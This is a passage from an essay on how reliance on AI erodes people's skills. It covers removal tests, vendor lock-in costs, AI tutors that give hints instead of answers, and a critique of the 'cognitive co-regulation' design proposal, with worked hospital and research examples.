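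Habit also matters. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. These were paid online workers who wanted to finish quickly, so they may have been able to work without AI but preferred not to.

When an organisation loses its AI, staff numbers can matter more than anyone's skill. Suppose ten people at the hospital each complete ten reviews a month. AI makes each person 2.5 times as fast, so the hospital keeps four of them and still gets 100 reviews. Without the AI, those four can complete only 40 a month, even if they have lost no skill. If they have also become 30 per cent slower at working alone, they complete 28. The hospital would have to hire and train six people to return to its old output, and it may have promised to deliver 100 reviews a month in the meantime.

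The supplier can profit from this. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year and an equally good competitor charges the same. If switching would cost $900,000 in retraining, new software and converted records, the current supplier could add almost $300,000 a year to a three-year contract before leaving would save the hospital money. If the hospital kept its records in an open format and cut the cost of switching to $150,000, the supplier could add only about $50,000 a year. Preparing to leave can therefore save the hospital more than it costs, even if the hospital stays.

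### The removal test

An organisation can measure dependence by withdrawing the AI and seeing how well people do. Let *B* be their score without AI at the start, *A* their score with it, and *R* their score without it after months of use. *A* − *B* is their gain from having the AI, and *B* − *R* is how much worse they have become at working without it. Most organisations track only *A*. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the same gap in research, where controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, and usage data cover far more people but do not record what they could do alone.

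The experiments described above are short removal tests.

| People tested without AI | After using AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, patients with an adenoma found | 22.4% | 28.4% (same doctors before AI) |
| Programmers, quiz score | 50% | 67% (others who learned without AI) |
| First fractions experiment, problems solved | 57% | 74% (others who worked alone) |
| Second fractions experiment, problems solved | 71% | 77% (others who worked alone) |

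Only the doctors could have lost a skill they had already mastered. In the other rows, the comparison group got extra practice, so the difference is mostly learning that the AI users missed. To distinguish lost skill from missed learning, an organisation needs to measure *B* in the same people before they start using AI, and it also needs a comparison group.

None of these tests continued long enough to show whether people recover. A doctor who has stopped concentrating might return to normal within days once she knows she is working without the software. Someone who has forgotten a skill will need longer, though relearning usually takes less time than learning it the first time. A programmer who never learned the library must start from the beginning. The hospital should therefore test people on their first day without AI and again after a few weeks of working without it. It can use old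 cases with known outcomes so that no patient is at risk.

The hospital can check judgement by repeating the test for automation bias with a confident but wrong summary from the AI. To find out whether it can stop using AI, the hospital has to have the whole team work without it for long enough to show how far behind the work falls, because four excellent reviewers would pass the test of skill and still leave 60 reviews undone every month.

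### Skills people can afford to give up

People have long given up skills as they adopted new tools. Few people now memorise long poems, do calculations by hand for a living or find their way by the stars. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, note that tools for memory and calculation have often led people to reorganise and specialise their thinking, without any general decline. A clinician quoted by The Hospitalist says the question in medicine is "when, where, and how" to limit what machines do, and whether the trade-off is acceptable.

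The trade-off can be favourable. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Where hospitals received AI, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, while at other hospitals it fell from 51.8 to 51.1. That suggests a gain of about 4.9 points. Suppose a hospital had this gain whenever its AI was on and the full Polish loss of 6 points whenever it was off. If *u* is the share of examinations without AI, the hospital would still come out ahead as long as

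4.9(1 − *u*) > 6*u*

or as long as *u* is below about 45 per cent. The two countries' doctors started from very different detection rates, so this is only a rough illustration. But a hospital whose AI fails one day a year would clearly gain, even if its doctors did worse on that day.

The calculator shows when it is safe to give up a skill. Many companies make cheap calculators, they almost never give a wrong answer, and a user who knows roughly what to expect will notice a typing mistake. A failed calculator does little harm, and enough people still understand arithmetic to build and check new ones. A search model in the hospital meets few of these conditions. Its mistakes can look like good answers, one company may control it, and a replacement may make the same mistakes. Aviation is a warning, since Fortune cites earlier evidence that professionals there relied on automation at the expense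 of safety.

Some skills are also necessary for learning or checking others. A programmer can safely forget how to spell a command, because the computer will reject a wrong one. But if she cannot tell when code does the wrong thing, she cannot supervise the AI that writes it. Calafiore describes an editorial that raises a similar concern about trainee doctors, whose lack of skill could stay hidden until they lose access to the AI. So the reply that people have safely given up many skills holds for experienced staff who hand over routine work with visible results. It is much weaker for beginners, and for judgements whose errors take years to appear.

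### Practice and answers of one's own

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more practice than one day in twenty would give, yet their detection rate in those examinations apparently fell. Something else may have caused the fall. Practice may work better if doctors find out how they did, just as people working with AI seem to need feedback to learn when it is wrong. A hospital could tell each doctor her detection rate with and without AI every few months, provided she had done enough examinations for a meaningful comparison.

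People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which gives them practice as well as an independent judgement. This takes time, but they need not do it for every case. Suppose the researcher takes ten minutes to assess a trial alone and two minutes to check the AI's assessment. If she checks every AI assessment but first assesses one trial in five herself, she averages 2 + 10/5 = 4 minutes a trial, 60 per cent less than if she assessed them all alone. She should pick those trials at random, because otherwise she may choose the easy ones.

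Software can encourage the same habit. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people left less of their thinking to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to reflect on it. Such feedback is easy to add to a product, but people may learn to ignore it if they can click past it.

### AI that teaches

An AI can also give hints and explanations instead of answers, and in three experiments people who used it this way later did about as well as people who had worked without AI. Students who used Bastani and colleagues' tutor got about the same exam scores as students without AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had mainly asked for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had worked alone and 65 per cent for people who had mainly asked for answers. The twelve programmers who used AI to understand the new library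 did about as well on the quiz as the programmers without AI.

In all three cases, AI that supported people's thinking did little or no harm, but it did not make them better at working alone. Only Bastani and colleagues decided at random who got hints, so the other two results may reflect the kind of people who ask for hints. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that who chooses to use the AI matters, because people who had it but reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, more than people who never had it. A good AI tutor might still raise skill over a whole school year, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

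Workers often feel they are learning. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9 per cent described doing work they could not do before. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. They may be right, but the survey did not test what they could do without it. The developers also wrote down knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that AI could follow it. If a company keeps those notes in its own files, they could help new staff or a different supplier's system take over the work.

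The greatest obstacle to using AI for teaching may be that many users just want answers. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, although they had no deadline and no penalty for mistakes. An assistant that refuses to give answers may lose those users to one that does. Schools and employers can choose an assistant that teaches for their students and trainees, but an adult at home will usually pick whatever is quickest.

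### Cognitive co-regulation

Gutoreva and colleagues made a broader proposal in May 2026, which they call cognitive co-regulation. They want designers to treat person and AI as one system in which each constrains the other. They argue that AI increasingly affects what people notice and which options they consider before they begin to reason deliberately, so a person who tries to supervise it from outside may be using ways of thinking that it has already changed. Under the proposal, people would keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation. The AI would show where its claims came from, indicate how uncertain it was, draw on different sources and prompt people to check when the stakes were high.

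Those design features are sensible, and some would bring in the independent evidence that makes errors shrink in the feedback example. Gutoreva and colleagues also rightly attribute the danger to unstructured delegation, in which people hand over evaluation without taking on any new role, rather than to the loss of skills as such. They cite a warning that regaining independent judgement could eventually become prohibitively difficult, but they don't measure that difficulty.

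The theory goes further than its evidence. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated it and that its main concepts are still hard to measure. They cite the 2024 survey by Vaccaro and colleagues for the claim that a well-designed division of work lets a team outperform either partner alone, but the survey included too few experiments with such a division to support that claim.

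They suggest measuring how closely a person is coupled to an AI by how much her decisions and the AI's reveal about each other. This could confuse dependence with accuracy. If a person and an AI each answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, they will agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

or about 90 per cent of them, even if they have never exchanged a word.

The researcher and the AI still need an outside check, even if we treat them as one system. If the AI has changed how she thinks, she may sincerely report that the partnership is going well even when it is not. A colleague who has not used the system, or a test on old trials with known faults, can show whether she is right. The hospital could test co-regulation in a similar way. It could give half of its researchers an assistant with the proposed features and the other half an ordinary one, withdraw both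 after six months, and compare how many faults each group finds.
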